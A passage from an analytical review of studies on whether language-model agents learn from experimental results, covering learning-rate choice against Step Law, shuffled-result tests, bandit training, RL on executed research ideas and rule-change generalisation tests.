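| 320 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | **1.05** | 2.75 |
| 640 | 0.40 | 0.27 | **0.67** | 1.21 | 1.47 |
| 1280 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.90 | **1.10** |

An agent that weighs perplexity against computation would choose a width of 640 under equal weights, 320 when computation counts triple and 1280 when perplexity counts triple. An agent that picks the middle width, or the one nearest 512, would choose 640 all three times. This test needs no new training runs, since perplexity and computation are already available for each architecture and only their weighted sum changes. The prompt would have to keep its examples from smaller models unchanged and state their original weights. If the researchers recomputed the examples with the new weights, the agent could again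 succeed by copying the best width from them.

A different menu would distinguish the two shortcuts. Given widths of 640, 1024 and 1280, all of which occur in the lookup table, an agent that picks the middle width would choose 1024, while one that picks the width nearest 512 would choose 640. Guo and colleagues report neither test, so the 640 in their case study supports all three explanations equally.

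### The learning rate and Step Law

The second case is a model with 537 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. During its own training, the agent starts to write that models with more parameters need a lower learning rate and that more tokens allow a slightly higher one. On the test, it chooses a learning rate of 0.00195 and a batch of 128 sequences, while the untrained agent chooses a learning rate of 0.0055.

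Here there is an independent yardstick, because the runs in the lookup table come from a study of exactly this relationship. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 3,700 language models with different learning rates and batch sizes. They fitted two formulas to the best settings and named them Step Law:

learning rate = 1.79 × N^−0.713 × D^0.307

batch size in tokens = 0.58 × D^0.571

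N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary, and D is the number of training tokens. The negative exponent means the best rate falls as models grow, and the positive ones mean the best rate and batch size rise with more data. For the test model, N^−0.713 is about 0.000000597 and D^0.307 is about 1,453, so the rate is 1.79 × 0.000000597 × 1,453, or about 0.00155. The batch formula gives about 442,000 tokens, or about 216 of the 2,048-token sequences that Li and colleagues used.

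The trained agent's learning rate is 26% above 0.00155, and the untrained agent's is 3.6 times that value. The nearest rate on the grid in the printed prompt is 0.00138, and the trained agent chose the next one up. Its batch size was also one grid step from the nearest option, 192. The directions in its stated rule both match the signs of the exponents. Guo and colleagues can fairly say that training moved the agent from a poor choice to a good one and that the rule it wrote down is correct for these data.

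This test was easier for Step Law than for the agent. Li and colleagues fitted the formula to models of up to 1 billion parameters and runs of up to 100 billion tokens, and held out only the largest combination. Its estimate for a model of 537 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore summarises known results and is not a blind prediction.

### From the stated rule to the chosen rate

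The agent's derivation is weaker than its choice. It recalls that the best rate was 0.00195 for a model with 268 million parameters and 0.00069 for one with 429 million. It then writes that the rate for 537 million should lie between those two values, adjusted slightly upwards for more tokens. But 537 million is larger than both model sizes, so by the agent's own rule the rate should start below 0.00069.

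If the two learning rates the agent recalled lie on a power law, extending it to 537 million parameters gives about 0.00042. This run has up to ten times as many tokens as the earlier ones, and for a tenfold increase Step Law would roughly double the rate, to 0.00085. The closest option on the grid is 0.00098, half of what the agent chose. The agent would therefore have made a worse choice if it had applied its stated rule consistently to the stated facts.

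The recalled facts are also weak evidence of a trend. Between them, the learning rate falls by a factor of 2.8 while the model grows by a factor of 1.6, but Step Law would predict that the rate falls by a factor of only 1.4. The best rate also varies for reasons other than model size. When Li and colleagues trained eight models with 429 million parameters on the same number of tokens and changed only their shape, such as the number of layers, the best rate ranged from 0.00098 to 0.00195.

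Copying explains the choice more simply, since 0.00195 is the rate the agent recalled for the 268-million-parameter model. Copying also works well here because Step Law gives the same rate, 0.00155, for the test experiment as for one of the training experiments, which used 268 million parameters and 4 billion tokens. The test experiment has twice as many parameters, which lowers the rate, and five times as many tokens, which raises it by about the same factor.

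The agent had also seen this model size in training. The training set included the same 537-million-parameter model with 2 billion tokens, for which Step Law gives a learning rate of about 0.00077. The natural way to apply the principle would have been to start from that model's best rate and roughly double it for ten times the data, but in the published reasoning the agent uses two other models instead.

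The other test experiments in this task would better distinguish copying from applying the rule. The table compares the copied rate of 0.00195 with Step Law in all five.

| Test experiment | Step Law's rate | Step Law's rate divided by 0.00195 |
|---|---|---|
| 537 million parameters, 20 billion tokens | 0.0016 | 0.8 |
| 429 million parameters, 20 billion tokens | 0.0018 | 0.9 |
| 268 million parameters, 20 billion tokens | 0.0025 | 1.3 |
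| 268 million parameters, 80 billion tokens | 0.0039 | 2.0 |
| 215 million parameters, 100 billion tokens | 0.0049 | 2.5 |

In the three shorter runs, an agent that always submitted 0.00195 would do nearly as well as one that knew the formula, but in the two longest runs that rate would be too low by a factor of two or more. The agent's low overall regret, and its lead over the baseline that reuses the best training configurations, suggest that it did not submit one copied rate everywhere. But regret averaged over experiments doesn't show which rates it chose. The agent's first choices in the two longest runs would be much better evidence of a principle than the trace Guo and colleagues printed.

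A numerical predictor would also be a useful comparison. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) describes one that predicts a training run's final loss from its full configuration. Its error was 20–40% lower than the Chinchilla law's, a standard formula that ignores the configuration. It also worked for runs with up to ten times the compute of any it had trained on. The test run in the case study needs about six times the compute of the largest training run, so a model without any written reasoning might also be able to extrapolate that far.

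### Two opposite errors

The untrained agent chooses too high a learning rate in one of Guo and colleagues' analyses and too low a rate in another. In the case study, it picks 0.0055 on the grounds that more tokens mean a higher rate, and ignores the number of parameters. Guo and colleagues call 0.0055 the highest rate available, but the grid in their printed prompt goes up to 0.011. In a separate analysis of the agent's search, its stated reasoning is that more parameters mean a lower rate, and it moves down to 0.0005 when the best rate was about 0.002.

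In both cases the agent over-extrapolated. Each of its trends holds in these data when the other quantity is fixed. Suppose the agent starts from a model with 268 million parameters and 2 billion tokens, where Step Law gives a learning rate of 0.00126, and has to move to 537 million parameters and 20 billion tokens. The extra tokens alone would multiply the rate by 2.03, to 0.0025, and the extra parameters alone would multiply it by 0.61, to 0.00077. Applying both gives 0.00155. The untrained agent's actual answers were further off than these one-sided values, so it also exaggerated whichever trend it followed.

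The prompt makes this mistake easy to make. Of the two lower-compute experiments in the printed example, the one with the smaller model and more data has the higher best rates. It is impossible to tell from those two experiments alone whether size or data was responsible. An agent may settle on either explanation, and the two imply opposite changes to the best rates when the new model is both larger and trained for longer.

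The nine training experiments contain enough information to separate the two trends, because they include the same model at two data sizes (for instance, 268 million parameters with 2 and 4 billion tokens) and different models with the same amount of data. An agent rewarded across all nine would do badly if it followed only one trend. This is the best argument for Guo and colleagues' interpretation, because the agent could have learned something general from training that it could not have learned from the prompt.

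Over-extrapolation also happens outside language models. In *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested power laws like Step Law on models with 22 to 707 million parameters, trained on 5 to 100 billion tokens. The laws fitted well over limited ranges, but at larger scales the best learning rate was higher than predicted. In one test, a law fitted to short runs that used 13% of the target run's compute gave a learning rate only about half the best one.

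To address this, they instead measured the effective learning rate, which is how much each update changes the direction of the model's weights, regardless of their size. It followed a much straighter line across scales. Whether a trend extrapolates can therefore depend on which quantity it describes, and a claim such as "larger models need lower rates" is too vague for a reader to tell where it will fail.

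### The flat region around the optimum

If the agent's derivation was faulty, its good result needs explaining. Much of the explanation is that many learning rates work almost equally well. Li and colleagues found that loss forms a bowl with a broad, nearly flat bottom when plotted against learning rate and batch size. Near the bottom of such a bowl, the extra loss grows roughly with the square of the error:

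extra loss ≈ k × (log of chosen rate − log of best rate)²

The constant k sets how steep the bowl is. Yang and colleagues' results for their largest model follow this pattern closely. An error of 0.21 in the logarithm of the rate added 0.0004 to the loss. An error of 0.81, about four times as large, added 0.0066, about sixteen times as much.

If the best learning rate in the case study was 0.00155, as Step Law predicts, the same formula implies that the untrained agent's error raised the loss about 30 times as much as the trained agent's did. An agent could reach the flat region by applying a joint rule, copying a rate from an earlier experiment or averaging the rates in its prompt, with barely any difference in loss. A good result on this task therefore rules out badly wrong rates such as 0.0055 but gives little evidence of which method the agent used.

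The flat bottom also matters for judging the reported gain. Guo and colleagues say the trained agent's choice was 0.67% better than that of the untrained agent, whose error they call catastrophic. They don't say what the percentage measures, but it is probably final loss, which the task minimises. They report a loss of about 2.3 in the search analysis, and 0.67% of that is about 0.015.

That is small in absolute terms but not negligible in pretraining. In Yang and colleagues' largest test, the gap of 0.0066 meant the run needed 17% more compute to reach the same loss. Li and colleagues report that Step Law came within 0.09% of the lowest loss in their held-out test, while the earlier formulas they compared were off by 0.37% to 0.95%. A 0.67% gain is therefore about as large as the difference between a good formula and a mediocre one.

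Regret can make the same gap look much larger, because its scale depends on the methods compared. If the worst method had a loss only 1% above the best, a loss 0.67% above the best would give a regret of 0.67.

### How widely the rule holds

The agent's rule about parameters has broad support. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) also found that the best rate falls as models grow. But it did not find a strong dependence on the number of tokens, and other results contradict the agent's rule about tokens outright.

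*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained a model with 208 million parameters on 10 to 166 billion tokens, using a different optimiser from the one used for Step Law. The best learning rate fell as the number of tokens grew, with an exponent of −0.32, the same value that Bjorck and colleagues had found with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. With this exponent, ten times the data roughly halves the best learning rate, whereas under Step Law it doubles the rate.

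The batch size probably accounts for part of the disagreement. In *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory*, Shulgin, von Rütte and colleagues (2026) derived scaling rules from mathematical bounds on how fast training can progress. With the model size and momentum (how much each update carries over from earlier ones) fixed, the best learning rate is proportional to the square root of the batch size divided by the number of tokens. At a fixed batch size, the best learning rate therefore falls as the data grow, and it can rise only if the batch size grows fast enough to compensate.

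Step Law's batch size grows with the amount of data, as D^0.571, but too slowly to keep the learning rate from falling under Shulgin and colleagues' formula, which gives a learning rate proportional to D^−0.21. Their analysis leaves out weight decay and learning-rate schedules, both of which Li and colleagues used, so it does not show that Step Law is wrong. In an independent refit, *Scaling Laws for Optimal LR and Batch Size*, the blogger lucaslingle ran over 1,800 experiments with a different dataset and approximately recovered how Step Law's settings depend on the amount of data, but not the exponent for model size.

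The rule "more tokens allow a slightly higher rate" thus holds for one way of training models. The training and test experiments in this task both come from Li and colleagues' runs and use that method, so the tests cannot show whether the agent knows when the rule applies. An agent that applied it to runs with a fixed batch size could change the rate in the wrong direction.

### What the model may have known already

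The agent may not have learned this rule from reinforcement learning. It starts from Qwen3, and the Step Law paper by Li and colleagues appeared in March 2025, only two months before Qwen3's technical report, so Qwen3's pretraining text may or may not have included the formula. But the broader advice that larger models need smaller learning rates is much older. Li and colleagues call it a fundamental principle and trace a formula for it back to 2020.

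Written sources are less consistent about the details. Li and colleagues write in one passage that the best rate increases with model size, although their fitted exponent is negative. A model trained on many of these sources could have seen both trends described in either direction.

The untrained agent's traces are more direct evidence. It cites the token trend in one analysis and the parameter trend in the other, so it could already state both halves of the rule before training on these experiments. It lacked the habit of applying them together and a sense of their relative size. The training probably taught it when to use familiar ideas and how far to trust them. That would be useful and could transfer to new cases, but it is a more modest achievement than discovering a principle from cheap experiments.

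Researchers could check whether the agent relied on prior knowledge by asking the untrained model, without any examples, how the best learning rate changes with model size and data. They could also test the agent on a table with the learning rates reversed, so that larger models needed higher ones. Prior knowledge would then hurt performance, and only an agent that had learned from the experiments would do well.

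### Three rounds of search

The strongest evidence for Guo and colleagues' interpretation is their analysis of the agent's successive trials on a pretraining experiment. They compared three versions of the 4-billion-parameter agent over three rounds and repeated each run three times.

| Version | First round: rate, batch | Second round: rate, batch |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no results from cheaper runs | 0.00075, 256 | 0.004, 768 |
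| Untrained, with those results | (not given) | 0.0005, 64 |
| Trained, with those results | 0.0015, 128 | 0.002, 128 (the best on the grid) |

The figures seem to be rounded, as the printed grid has rates of 0.00138 and 0.00195 but not 0.0015 or 0.002. Without earlier results, the untrained agent jumped around the grid and did not analyse its first result. When given earlier results, it searched a smaller area, but in the wrong place. The trained agent started close to the optimum and reached it in the second round, and its choices stayed close together across repeated runs.

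The last two versions had the same kind of information and started from the same model, so training is the most likely reason for the better first choice. The comparison also shows that examples from runs that used less compute can mislead an agent that has not learned to combine them. Guo and colleagues describe the trained agent's reasoning as a "search prior", an initial belief about where good settings lie, and the first-round choice supports that description.

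Their account of the second round is less well supported. They call the step from 0.0015 to 0.002 an informed adjustment, but the agent had seen only one result from this experiment, and a single loss value cannot show whether a higher or lower learning rate would be better. The reward also ruled out repeating a configuration, so the agent had to choose a new one. If it moved one grid step at random in either learning rate or batch size, it had four options and a one-in-four chance of landing on the best setting.

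The agent may well have had a good reason to go up, such as the larger number of tokens or a rate it remembered from an earlier experiment. But it would have had either reason before the first trial. The successful second step is therefore further evidence that the agent's initial beliefs were accurate, not that it learned from the first trial's result.

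## Whether models use the experimental results they are given

When an agent's second trial beats its first, the agent may have learned from the first result, or it may have made another good guess from prior knowledge. The permuted-label test distinguishes these explanations. Researchers keep the agent, the task and the list of configurations already tried the same, but shuffle the reported outcomes so that each configuration appears with another's result. The agent's choices should then get worse if it learns from results, but not if it relies on prior knowledge.

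Shuffling the results is a cleaner test than deleting them because it removes only the link between each configuration and its outcome. The prompt keeps the same length, configurations and range of values.

### Shuffled results in gene experiments

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, ran the test on BioDiscoveryAgent, a system that prompts a language model to choose which genes to switch off in human cells. The goal is to find hits, which are genes that strongly change a measured trait, such as the production of an immune signal, when switched off. Each of the five datasets covers more than 18,000 genes, including 654 to 943 hits. The agent picks 128 genes in each of five rounds and reads the results after each round. In the control version, Gupta and colleagues shuffled both the measured values and the hit labels.

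The table gives the number of hits after five rounds, averaged over the five datasets.

| Model | True results | Shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |
| Genes picked at random | 30.3 | – |

Claude found far more hits than random picking would, but none of its averages fell when the results it was given were shuffled, so its advantage came from what it already knew about genes. Someone who saw only the 53 hits would probably have thought it had learned from five rounds of experiments.

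The two smaller models are weaker evidence because their performance with true results was already close to random picking, so shuffling the results could not lower it much. They clearly failed to turn real results into hits, but they may have lacked the knowledge to name better genes even if they took the results into account.

The results did contain usable information. Gupta and colleagues gave them to two classical methods, which compared genes using the language model's internal representation of each gene. Linear UCB, a relative of the UCB1 algorithm that assumes similar genes behave similarly, beat the agent in eight of ten comparisons with the smaller models. Gaussian-process optimisation found 148 hits on one dataset where the Llama agent found 39, but it did worse than that agent on three of the other four. When linear UCB used representations built from gene data instead, it averaged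 84 hits and beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on all five datasets.

Prior knowledge still helped in a hybrid method, where the language model names only five genes per round and a program fills the batch with untested genes similar to them. With Claude 4 Sonnet naming the genes, the hybrid averaged 91 hits, compared with 48 when the five were chosen at random. It did less well on molecules, which are far more numerous than genes, so a model is less likely to know any given candidate. In a search for molecules with high ionisation energy, linear UCB found 283 and the best version of the hybrid found about 200.

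### Models that overreact to results

Gupta and colleagues counted hits, so their test could miss an agent that reads the results and changes its choices without finding more hits. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, examined the choices made by five newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. The models worked through seven tables of finished experiments in ten batches each. One table holds 1,728 versions of a chemical reaction that differ in base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature.

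A separate language model read each reasoning trace and estimated how likely the agent thought it was that each option, such as a particular ligand, belonged in the best combination. Akke and colleagues also inferred these beliefs from the batches the agent chose. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.76.

They then compared the beliefs with a property of any agent that follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Such an agent cannot predict the direction of its next change in belief. For example, if it gives a ligand a 60% chance of being the best, and a good or a bad result is equally likely, it can consistently move to 80% after a good result and 40% after a bad one, because the average is still 60%. Moving to 90% or 20% would be an overreaction, because the average is 55% and the agent could have foreseen the drop. Across many updates, such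 overreaction makes high beliefs tend to fall and low ones tend to rise.

All five models overreacted to the results, and their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as after later ones. They did so even in a "blind" version of the task, in which arbitrary words replaced the chemical names and the models had no relevant prior knowledge. On average, full chemical information helped only about as much as one extra batch of data, with an interval that includes zero. These findings are inconsistent with the models ignoring their results.

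The models were much worse at choosing what to try next. They mentioned exploration in 92% of their traces, but their proposals stayed close to combinations already in the prompt. When the reasoning models stated a stronger intention to explore, their choices were no more novel, and explicitly telling them to explore made no difference. When Akke and colleagues removed the past results from the prompt and let the agent access them only through a statistical tool, it explored about as much as Thompson sampling, a classical method, but this had no clear effect on its scores.

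Akke and colleagues suggest that this could explain the earlier shuffling result. If a model stays near the points in its prompt, shuffling their outcomes may barely change the search, because the points stay the same. They did not run the shuffled test, and the explanation is incomplete. The success of Gupta and colleagues' hybrid suggests that hits tend to resemble other hits, so a model that stayed near the true hits should have beaten one that stayed near false ones. Either the gene agents made little use of which points were good, or the newer models respond more to results than the older ones did. Running the shuffled test on the newer models would help to decide between these explanations.

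### Language models against classical optimisers

Tuning a training run is closer to the task of Guo and colleagues' agent. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods on *autoresearch*, a public project in which a language model repeatedly changes the training script of a small model with about 50 million parameters. Each method had three runs, each with 24 hours of training on one GPU, and each trial within a run trained the model for five minutes. Most methods could change only 14 settings within fixed ranges, but one version of the agent could rewrite the code freely.

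The score is the number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. The starting script scores about 0.991.

| Method | Best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |
| Hybrid with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 15% |
| TPE (classical) | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, editing code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES (classical) | 0.9785 | 16% |
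| Qwen3.5-27B, editing code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| LLAMBO with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9862 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |

Within the 14 settings, the language models made poor use of their results in two ways. The plain agent was given a history that grew to nearly 300 trials but hardly moved from the starting configuration. Its average step was about a seventh the size of TPE's, and it finished behind random search. LLAMBO, which uses the language model to predict results in place of a statistical surrogate, tried a wide range of configurations but kept proposing models too large for the GPU. Its prompts listed the earlier crashes, yet it crashed nearly as often as random search.

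A strong model did better when it edited code. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that Opus 4.6 still fell short of TPE, but the gap of 0.0002 is about a tenth of the variation between runs, so the two effectively tied. Opus could also make changes that TPE could not, so the tie does not show that it learned from its trials as well as TPE did. The Qwen models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, which makes their results weaker evidence about models trained to reason.

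In the hybrid, CMA-ES keeps track of the results. It maintains a current best guess, a step size and a matrix of how the settings vary together, and updates all three after each trial. On 30% of trials, the language model receives these values and may replace the proposed configuration, which it nearly always does. In one run, it switched the model being tuned to a memory-saving form of attention, using knowledge that CMA-ES does not have.

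In that run, the language model made 32% of the proposals and produced 25% of the improvements, so its proposals were no more successful than the algorithm's. The combination still beat CMA-ES alone, perhaps because the algorithm also learned from the model's trials. When the 27-billion-parameter model made 80% of the proposals, the score worsened to 0.9902.

Fine-tuning may be able to teach a language model this kind of record-keeping. In *SemanticOpt*, Meindl, Tian and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate over 100,000 runs of Bayesian optimisation. Before fine-tuning, the model made good first proposals and then stalled; afterwards, it kept improving. Because it learned by imitating an optimiser, its success does not show that reward alone would teach the same skill.

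### Reinforcement learning from executed research ideas

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang et al., 2026) used the results of real experiments as the reward. The system takes a research idea in plain language, has a language model write the code, runs it on GPUs and returns a score. The two tasks are to improve the pretraining of a small model within 25 minutes and to improve a GRPO run that trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model in mathematics.

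They first tried an evolutionary search, which doesn't change the model's parameters. After each round, a program puts earlier ideas and their scores into the prompt and asks for variants of the best ones, along with some new ideas. With this search, Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%. On the pretraining task, GPT-5 found better ideas with the search than by sampling the same number of ideas without feedback. Strong models can therefore build on results in a prompt, although here the program selected the best earlier ideas for them.

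Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, sampling 128 ideas at a time for pretraining and 256 for mathematics. The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 for pretraining and from 0.253 to 0.343 for mathematics, but the best reward in each batch did not rise on either task. Two simple changes, swapping one normalisation method for another and averaging the model's parameters over time, accounted for 51 of the 128 pretraining ideas at the start and 119 by the end. The reasoning traces also became much shorter.

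The objective explains much of this. GRPO raises the average reward, which for a fixed prompt is

average reward = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃ + …

where p is the probability that the model proposes an idea and r is that idea's average reward. A weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the largest r. The model therefore gains by repeating the single most dependable idea, and earns nothing extra for including one brilliant idea among 128.

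The scoring strongly favoured ideas whose code ran reliably. The pretraining reward was 1 divided by the loss, or 0 if the code failed. The unmodified script had a loss of 3.255, for a reward of 0.307, and the best idea from the evolutionary search had a loss of 3.141, for a reward of 0.318. Going from a crash to the unmodified script's loss therefore raised the reward about 27 times as much as going from there to the best idea's loss. An idea that matched the best result but failed more than 3.5% of the time would have a lower average reward than a change that always ran but did not affect the loss.

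The reported rise from 0.194 to 0.246 could have come entirely from fewer crashes. If every working idea had only matched the original script, an increase in working ideas from 63% to 80% would have produced the same rise. Si and colleagues found that ideas with longer reasoning failed more often, which helps explain why the reasoning traces became shorter.

Every prompt also contained the same starting code and no record of earlier experiments or their results, so the model could do no better in training than repeat a stored answer. Si and colleagues tried adding past ideas to the prompt, rewarding longer output and penalising similar ideas, but stopped after seeing no clear gain early on. Training on mathematics can also narrow the range of a model's answers, but each mathematics problem has its own solution.

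### Training on bandit problems

A model cannot solve bandit problems by memorising the answer. It repeatedly chooses among several arms, each with an unknown average payoff, and researchers draw new averages for each episode. The arms have arbitrary labels such as colours or numbers, so the model can learn which is best only from the results of its choices.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found that Gemma 2 models without further training stopped trying new arms too early in bandit tasks. With ten arms and 50 trials, the 2-billion-parameter model tried only 40% of the arms and the larger ones 65%. The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever arm appeared most often in its prompt, regardless of the reward. The 27-billion-parameter model correctly calculated which arm the UCB algorithm would choose in 87% of its traces. When it did, it still chose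 the arm that had looked best so far 58% of the time and the arm it had calculated only 21% of the time.

Reinforcement learning lowered regret and raised the smallest model's coverage, the share of arms it tried, by 12 percentage points. An extra reward for trying a new arm raised coverage further, from 50% to 70%. Schmied and colleagues tested only episodes of 50 trials, so they could not see what the model would do over a longer run.

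Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on episodes of 50 trials with five arms and tested them on episodes of 300. They also switched payoff types between training and testing, with wins or losses in one and continuous values that could be negative in the other. They rewarded one version for its payoffs and another for matching UCB's choices, and trained a third by SFT on worked UCB calculations.

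The trained 7-billion-parameter models did about as well as classical algorithms, including in the longer episodes. With continuous payoffs, the untrained model chose the best arm in 63% of 300 trials, and the models trained by reinforcement learning chose it in 80% to 86%. Since the best arm changed from episode to episode, this is direct evidence that training with reward can teach a model to use results.

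Transfer to new kinds of payoff was less consistent. The SFT model trained on wins and losses made arithmetic errors on negative payoffs, which had never appeared in its training. The model rewarded for matching UCB performed well after the same change. Models rewarded only by payoffs also transferred, but their worst episodes varied more. A 3-billion-parameter model failed to learn from a payoff-based reward, though it could learn from UCB's choices.

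The trained models also stopped trying some arms too soon. Chen and colleagues counted the episodes in which a model never chose the best arm in the second half of 300 trials. This happened in none of the untrained model's episodes, 5% to 9% of episodes after reinforcement learning, and 5% of UCB's. With only 64 episodes per method, those percentages correspond to three to six episodes, so the difference from UCB is uncertain.

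The reasoning traces suggest a mechanism. UCB scores each arm by its average payoff plus a bonus for uncertainty:

UCB score = average payoff + C × √(log t / n)

Here t is the number of trials so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried the arm, and C sets the strength of the bonus. The model rewarded for matching UCB wrote a different bonus in 98% of its traces:

learned score = average payoff + C × √(log(n + 1) / n)

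Suppose C is 0.5, the leading arm averages 1.0, and another arm has averaged 0.3 in two tries. Under UCB, that arm's bonus grows from 0.61 at trial 20 to 0.81 at trial 200. Its score is then 1.11, above the leader's 1.08, so UCB tries it again. Under the learned formula, the bonus stays at 0.37 until the agent tries the arm again. With a score of only 0.67, the arm may never be retried, even if it is the best one and its first two payoffs were unlucky.

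The model's choices matched this formula better than they matched UCB, although it often miscalculated. Chen and colleagues attribute the greedier formula to the reward. UCB mostly picks the best-looking arm later in an episode, so a model can earn most of the reward by doing the same. The model had written the correct formula early in training, but further training replaced it with the greedier one.

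Reinforcement learning increased exploration in one bandit study and reduced it in the other, possibly because the models started out behaving differently. Before training, the small Gemma model kept choosing the same few arms, while the Qwen model chose the best-looking arm only about half the time. Training may have moved both towards the amount of exploration that works well within 50 trials, which is too little for some longer tasks.

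### A permuted-label test for a configuration agent

Guo and colleagues' agent gets results from its own trials and from the lower-compute runs listed in its prompt. Shuffling each set separately would show which the agent uses. In one test, the lookup table would return another configuration's result after each trial. In the other, the prompt would present randomly chosen configurations as the best from the lower-compute runs.

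| What the agent relies on | Shuffled results of its own trials | Shuffled cheaper runs |
|---|---|---|
| A stored answer | No change | No change |
| A rule applied to the cheaper runs | No change | Worse from the first trial |
| A search | Worse from the second trial | Worse first trial if the search starts from them, then recovery |

The test would need tasks on which the agent's first choice is poor. In the published search example, the agent started close to the optimum, so false results could hardly have made its choices worse. The GRPO experiments with misleading training data would be more suitable because the agent has to correct a wrong expectation. Researchers should also record which configurations the agent chooses, since a large change in settings near a flat optimum can produce only a small change in regret.

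In their ablations, Guo and colleagues removed information from the untrained model's prompt but did not shuffle any results. In *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, Hur and Lee (2026) adopt the shuffling test as a standard for laboratory agents. An agent passes only if its selections change when the labels are shuffled. They plan to measure sensitivity to feedback in an agent that designs experiments for antibody production, but have not yet reported a result.

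## Changing the rules after training

Shuffling the results tests whether a model uses what it observes. To test whether it follows its instructions, researchers train it under one rule, state a different rule in the test prompt, and check whether its answers change to match. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al.) bases the claim in its title largely on this test, and much of the later dispute concerns results on the paper's card game.

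### A card game and a street route

In the card game, the model receives four playing cards and must combine their values into a formula that equals 24, using each card once. In training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test, they count as 11, 12 and 13. Every test hand contains at least one of these cards, and the prompt states the new values.

In training, a jack counts as 10, so the hand jack, 2, 3, 5 can make 24 as (J + 2) × (5 − 3). If the jack counts as 11 instead, that formula gives 26, and a correct answer is J × 2 + 5 − 3. A model can get this hand right by reading the new rule and redoing the arithmetic, but not by reusing a stored formula from training.

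In the navigation task, the model follows written directions along a route, one action at a time. It turns by compass direction in training, such as "north" or "southeast", but must use relative directions in the test, such as "left" or "slightly right".

Chu and colleagues first used SFT to teach Llama-3.2-Vision-11B the output format. Without this initial training, reinforcement learning failed in the card game because the model's rambling responses could not be scored. They then trained that model further with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal compute. Each task had a text version and a version with images. The table gives accuracy under the new rule, counted per hand for cards and per step for navigation.

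| Task | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Reinforcement learning helped and SFT hurt in all four cases, but the gains with cards were small. After reinforcement learning, the model still failed on 85% of the hands presented as text.

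The new rule in the navigation task is easy to follow, which makes the apparently stronger result there less impressive. A typical instruction in the prompt is "First, turn left to face east", which contains both the old answer, east, and the new one, left, so the model only has to copy a different word from the same sentence.

The 1.3% probably also overstates the damage from SFT. An episode ends when the model uses up its two attempts at a step, and the published routes begin with a turn, so a model that gets the first turn wrong never reaches the forward steps. It should get those steps right even if it kept using compass words, because the command for moving forward is the same under both rules.

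The two methods also differed in that the SFT examples were single correct answers, whereas reinforcement learning in the card game allowed the model up to five attempts, with a message from the checker after each failure. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new rule by 0.48 percentage points with one attempt and by 5.99 with ten. Some of what transferred may therefore have been skill at correcting an answer after feedback.

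Chu and colleagues tried to rule out the training data as the cause. They ran SFT on examples that included errors and the checker's messages, and accuracy under the new rule still fell. They concluded that SFT itself caused the drop.

### Ignored instructions and missing skill

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) separates two reasons for failing under a changed rule. In the card game, the response lists each card's value before giving the formula. For jack, 2, 3, 5 with the jack at 11, a model may ignore the new rule and write the values 10, 2, 3, 5, followed by the old formula. Or it may follow the rule and write 11, 2, 3, 5, but lack the skill to find a formula that works. Lin and colleagues called a response valid if it used the stated values in a legal formula, and measured validity separately from success.

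Their second task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models to give the commands up, down, left and right, then renamed the commands in the test prompt, for example as 1, 2, 3 and 4. During SFT on answers without reasoning, validity under the new names fell quickly, and success fell to zero.

A further test showed that the models could still play. Lin and colleagues kept the new names in the prompt but scored the answers by the old names. Qwen2.5-7B then solved 93% of puzzles, against 98% with the normal prompt. The model had kept a working procedure for pushing boxes but had learned to ignore the list of commands, because the list never varied in training. This doesn't fit Chu and colleagues' definition of memorisation, which is producing near-exact copies of training examples.

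One fix was to vary that instruction during training. When each Sokoban training example used four random words as commands, Qwen solved 84% to 92% of puzzles with unfamiliar command names. For the card game, Lin and colleagues trained the model with several sets of card values, such as 8 for every face card, or 7, 8 and 9 for the three face cards. They also tried training on examples with worked reasoning instead of only the answers. The table gives Qwen's success rates in the card game.

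| Training | Faces = 10 (original rule) | Faces = 5 | Faces = 12 | Faces = 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers, one rule | 61% | 23% | 7% | 6% |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 78% | 71% | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on worked reasoning, one rule | 95% | 90% | 85% | 86% |
| SFT on worked reasoning, varied rules | 96% | 93% | 90% | 89% |
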